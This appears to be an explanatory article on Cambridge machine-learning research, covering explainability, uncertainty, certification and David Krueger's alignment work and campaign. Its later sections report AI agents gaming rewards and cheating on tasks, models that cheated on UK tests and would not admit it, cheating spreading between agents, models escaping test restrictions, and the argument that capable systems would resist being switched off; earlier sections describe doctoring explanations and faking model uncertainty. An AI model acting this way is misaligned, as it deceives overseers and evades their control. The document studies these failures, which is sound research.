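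In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied who sees such explanations. They interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations had used them. Most of the explanations went to engineers, who used them to find faults in their own models.

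One company worked with lenders on credit-risk models. Before a launch, risk analysts checked the Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the inputs a person would use. Loan officers could see the values too, but the company had not yet managed to show them to applicants. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and it often picked out a few very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium.

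Other organisations worried that explanations would leak private data, or found that explanations clashed with experts' judgement. Most organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably keener on openness than the average company. Even so, Bhatt and colleagues found that little of this openness reached the public. The interviews are now at least seven years old and can't show what companies do today.

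Even giving applicants the explanations would not be enough, as members of the same group found. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) showed in *You shouldn't trust me* that someone can alter a trained model so that many popular scoring methods no longer reveal its discriminatory use of a sensitive input. The model's accuracy hardly changes. An auditor who relied on the scores could clear a model that still discriminates.

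A company defending itself to a regulator may have a reason to doctor explanations, while an engineer looking for faults would have little reason to. But explanations can also fail without any bad intent. An audit that Ghassemi (2022) co-wrote tested four popular explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the American justice system. The explanations matched the model significantly more closely for some protected groups than for others.

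### Showing uncertainty, and faking it

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2021), Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues proposed another kind of openness, telling people how sure the model is. Bhatt, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, divides the work into measuring uncertainty, using it and communicating it. A lender could use uncertainty estimates to pass doubtful applications to a person. They could also help expose unfairness, because a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high for a group with few examples in the data. They are less likely to expose a biased measurement. If a model treats the arrests in police records as crimes, more records will make it more confident without correcting the error.

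One way to communicate uncertainty is a *prediction set*, a list of possible answers long enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In a study by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), people labelling pictures found these lists more useful than a single answer and trusted them more. Some lists were too long to help, so the researchers had the system leave certain pictures entirely to the person and show shorter lists for the rest. Bhatt reports that this also made the person and the model more accurate as a team.

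A dishonest institution can abuse this kind of caution. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, including Weller, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to report low confidence about them, then sends them into a review so tedious that many give up. The model's predictions stay correct, so an audit of its accuracy finds nothing wrong. In a test on credit data, the researchers targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the total. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92%.

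Their proposed check relies on calibration. If a model reports 60% confidence about some applicants but is right about 94% of them, its low confidence looks suspicious. An auditor runs the model on a set of reference cases, sorts the answers into bands by confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each band. In the credit test, the gap was 11 percentage points in the band that the manipulation targeted. The average gap across all cases rose only from about 1 point to 3, so it helps to look at the bands separately.

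A dishonest lender might also send the auditor made-up confidence figures. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The lender commits to one model, then proves that this model produced the answers and that the gap in every band is below a public limit. The auditor never sees the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the credit model, or 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. For a larger image model, the estimate was 333 seconds per case, or more than five weeks for the same audit.

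The check works only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people. A bad result doesn't prove dishonesty, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. A lender could also pass the check and still be unfair. For example, a bank with few past customers from a minority may be honestly unsure about new applicants from that group, who would then face the same tedious review.

### Letting people correct the system

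A reviewer needs some way to put a doubtful case right. *Concept-based models* offer one by splitting a prediction into two steps. The first step estimates concepts that a person would recognise, and the second uses those concepts to predict the outcome. For an X-ray of a knee, the concepts might be a narrowed joint (n) and a bone spur (s), each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose the second step computes

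P(arthritis) = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 2n − 4s))

If the first step gives n = 1 and s = 0.1, the probability of arthritis is 35%. A radiologist who sees a spur can change s to 1, which raises the probability to 95%. With an ordinary network, the radiologist could only overrule the final answer.

This works if the list of concepts covers what matters and the person knows better than the model. If the knee has a problem that isn't on the list, the person has no concept to correct. Weller's group has also questioned the assumption that the person knows better. Collins, Barker and colleagues studied corrections from people who are unsure in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023).

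People's judgement was also the weak point in *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (2024), a study by Collins, Jiang and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Participants, from students to professors, used language models to help prove theorems and rated the answers. They found some incorrect answers helpful, and, according to Bhatt, participants who lacked confidence rated some wrong answers as right. Regular users of language models tended to ask for definitions instead of giving the model the whole problem.

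The models in that study are now outdated. By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The finding about unconfident users may well have held up better, because it concerns people and because a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

Bhatt has studied when people should have AI help at all. He and Valerie Chen led the development of a system that learns which questions to offer each person help on. In tests, people did about as well with it as with other ways of providing help, at lower cost. He and the legal scholar Holli Sargeant use the term "algorithmic resignation" for deliberately withdrawing AI assistance in some situations. For example, a hospital might give one doctor full access to a system and another only partial access.

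### Certification

Most loan applicants will never inspect a lender's model, so someone else has to. Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, including Weller and Bhatt, piloted certification in the financial industry in *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (2025). Each certificate applies to a system in a particular use, so a certificate for a model used in credit decisions would not cover the same model in hiring.

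An assessor can certify things that leave evidence, such as whether a lender keeps proper records, whether a person reviews appeals, and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy on a given set of cases. That assurance weakens once the lender retrains the model or attracts different customers. If the assessor relies on the lender's own explanations, the manipulation that Dimanov and colleagues demonstrated could defeat the test. An assessor can also measure the lending rates in groups A and B, but legislators, regulators or the lender must decide whether the rates should be equal.

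## The case for studying alignment failures and restraining AI

David Krueger studies how training can produce an AI system that pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. He thinks a sufficiently capable system of this kind could cause human extinction.

Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he came across deep learning in Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and realised that it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He went to study under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. He hoped that the experts there would have good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about the question. He said that for most of his career, researchers feared that talking about extinction would damage their own careers.

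Krueger argues that AI companies are openly trying to build systems smarter than people without a reliable way to give them the goals the companies intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more power and isn't switched off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist control. A company that slows down to solve the problem may lose to one that doesn't. He therefore calls advanced AI an "unprecedented global coordination challenge" on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page. He thinks technical research could help a good deal but probably won't decide the outcome.

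### A safety lab inside CBL

He made these arguments while running a technical research group, Krueger's AI Safety Lab (KASL), which began in 2021 as part of CBL and received a $200,000 grant for computing that February. According to the funder's notes in *David Krueger*, the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them state-of-the-art. The funder also hoped that a professor with a safety lab would train a steady supply of new researchers. KASL had ties to two Cambridge groups with the same aim: the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), which introduces students to the field, and ERA, which runs a research fellowship.

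People had been arguing informally about misaligned AI for years. Krueger wanted to formalise and test their worries, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023).

### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a reward for doing well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

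*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues think it may be more dangerous than ordinary failure, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about a very bad result, while one that loses its competence can only do harm by accident.

The same thing happened in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

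Even the coin agent's mistaken goal was hard to identify, because the agent's two parts had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin. The critic, which estimated future reward, gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor, which chose the agent's moves, ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

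Krueger joined the project after its first public draft, and proposed a definition that would look familiar to the lab's Bayesians. Take the path τ that an agent follows in the new situation. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path averaged over many goals an agent might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over fixed rules of behaviour that pursue no goal. If the agent earns little reward and

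p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

on average over its paths, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost, the figure was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the coin agent pursue it much more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough to make an agent look for coins anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate because they had set up the confusion themselves, while the developer of a general-purpose system would have to guess which goals the system might confuse.

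These are small games, and the training signal was ambiguous. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward, so nothing the agent saw in training counted against running right. Langosco and colleagues concede that failure is unavoidable in such a case if the learning method favours the wrong goal, but they reply that complex tasks have many such substitute goals.

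Another of their experiments supports this reply. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth hunting for. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys and earning reward had never been quite the same thing in training, but the agent still learned to overvalue keys.

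### When a stated reward is safe to pursue

The coin agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Designers can also choose the wrong reward, as in a boat-racing game where the boat spun in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course. Scoring well on the stated reward while doing worse at the intended task is called *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), on which Krueger was a senior author, gave the first formal definition of the term.

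Call an agent's rule for choosing actions a policy. Suppose policies A, B and C are truly worth 1, 3 and 2, and the stated reward, or proxy, scores them 1, 2 and 3. Moving from A to B improves both numbers, so the designer has every reason to trust the proxy. Moving from B to C raises the proxy from 2 to 3 and lowers the true value from 3 to 2. A proxy is *hackable* if any two policies π and π′ satisfy

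J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that reward hacking is very hard to rule out. If the agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a narrow range, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates them all equally. The proof works because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in policy will raise one and lower the other.

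A cleaning robot's owner might value an hour of work in the kitchen or the bedroom at 1 point each, while a proxy for that value gives 1 point for the kitchen but only 0.9 for the bedroom. If the robot swaps 60 minutes in the bedroom for 57 more in the kitchen, the proxy rises by 0.05 and the true value falls by 0.05. If the robot can only clean each room for a full hour or skip it, the same proxy is safe, because no choice that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that with a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

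The theorem also doesn't distinguish small harms from large ones, so the robot's three lost minutes of cleaning count as hacking just as a disaster would. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy correlated with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously established that even slightly wrong rewards could be catastrophic, which is the claim Krueger's larger argument depends on most.

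### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a *reward model* on people's judgements and use it to score the language model's outputs. If they keep training the language model to raise those scores, its answers eventually get worse even though the scores keep rising.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this with ensembles, which the lab's work on uncertainty had already made familiar. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points, and gave low scores to answers on which the five disagreed. Their uncertainty-weighted score is

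mean of the five scores − λ × their variance

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because one model has made a generous mistake. Its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its score drops to 1 and the second answer wins. A simpler rule, taking the lowest of the five scores, also picks the second answer.

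Paying people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so the researchers used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate how often real judges disagree. In one test, they generated up to 12,500 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the true quality of the chosen answers by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, quality still fell eventually under plain averaging, but not under the two cautious rules.

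When they trained the language model itself by reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it. Removing it also required a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

Researchers at Google were more cautious about ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task on preferences from human annotators, five from each of five separately pretrained language models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles worked better when their models came from different pretraining runs than when they all came from the same run.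 Coste and colleagues had combined five models from the same run.

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, but neither eliminated reward hacking. When all the members of an ensemble gave high scores to long summaries, the language model learned to write summaries that were too long. Chat assistants overused stock answer formats for the same reason. Ensembles that measure uncertainty also miss errors that all their members share.

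### Cheating by current agents

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. By 2026 it was common enough for several groups to measure it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety-testing company Gray Swan, records how often 20 models cheat on 25 sets of ordinary tasks. In late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported Gray Swan's figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

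The spread suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating. Still, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs will cheat about eight times in a thousand tasks. Harder tests can also produce worse results. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

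Agents also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Krueger's group had warned about capable systems pursuing the score instead of the task, and these experiments show this happening on a small scale, though they don't show any agent trying to seize power.

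### Abilities that training hides

Developers usually try to correct bad behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Samyak Jain and colleagues, including Krueger, examined the internal workings of small models before and after fine-tuning. They found that it mostly added what they called a wrapper, a thin layer of new behaviour over the model's existing abilities. It rarely removed the old abilities, and a little more training could bring them back.

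In a 2025 paper, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui, Weller, Krueger and others reported a similar result for *unlearning*, which is meant to make a model forget particular data. After further training on other examples, image classifiers often recovered the forgotten ones. Both results come from fairly simple settings. If they hold for large models, a model that passes a safety test after fine-tuning may still have the ability that worried its developers, and anyone who can train it further may be able to recover it.

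Krueger's students and collaborators also worked on what counts as manipulation by an AI system, on the limits of training from human feedback, on scaling laws that allow for sudden changes in a model's progress, and on grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Usman Anwar led a survey of the field, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). It set out 18 problems, from poor scientific understanding of the models to weak governance, and more than 200 research questions.

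Krueger's and Weller's groups collaborated on *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), led by Alan Chan. The *David Krueger* page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists both men as authors, along with Bhatt, Langosco and Nitarshan Rajkumar. They argued that systems become more agentic as people give them vaguer instructions, longer plans and more direct influence on the world, and that researchers should anticipate the harms before such systems are widespread. They also insisted that developers remain responsible for what their systems do, and treated unfairness to particular groups and a gradual loss of human control as parts of one problem.

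### From the laboratory to a campaign

Krueger's work became much more public in 2023. Evitable's fundraising page on Manifund credits him with initiating that year's one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*. The statement made it easier to discuss extinction in public, but it named no policy, which probably helped it attract heads of AI companies.

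The same year he became a research director on the founding team of what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, where Gal also worked. He has since called many methods for dealing with the risk "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. In 2024 he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others. The paper, published in *Science*, urged large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to prepare much stronger oversight. That year he left Cambridge for the University of Montreal and Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded.

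In 2025 he started a non-profit, Evitable, to inform and organise the public and end the race to superintelligence. Its main message is that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice". In his launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, he called Evitable a bet that society will reject AI.

His demands in 2026 went well beyond the *Science* paper. In August, after AI companies had disclosed that their models had escaped test restrictions and broken into other systems, he told Democracy Now! that people should expect this, given how primitive the methods of control are (*Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, 2026). He called for regulation and moratoriums. In September he rejected an industry slowdown plan as insufficient (Vennavally-Rao, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, 2026). He wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do, with the United States and China doing most of the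 enforcing. According to Merion West, he has suggested that the surest way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips.

### The case against a halt

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI doing AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. On this view, institutions have time to adapt. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

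Krueger had already answered the appeal to resilience in an essay that January, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), arguing that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true, but it settles the matter only for people who already think extinction is a serious possibility. Resilience works by recovering from failures and learning from them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), people who fear superintelligence reply that it would act too fast and too cleverly for anyone to recover, so the danger has to be prevented in advance.

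KASL's experiments give good reason to expect that some trained systems will pursue the wrong goal, but they cannot settle this disagreement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could accept that finding without changing their advice. They would change it if there were evidence that such a system could overcome everyone trying to stop it.

A halt would probably be easier to enforce by limiting chip production than by limiting research, because few factories can make the most advanced chips. But hospitals, laboratories and weather services also use those chips, and would lose access to new ones along with the companies racing to build superintelligence.
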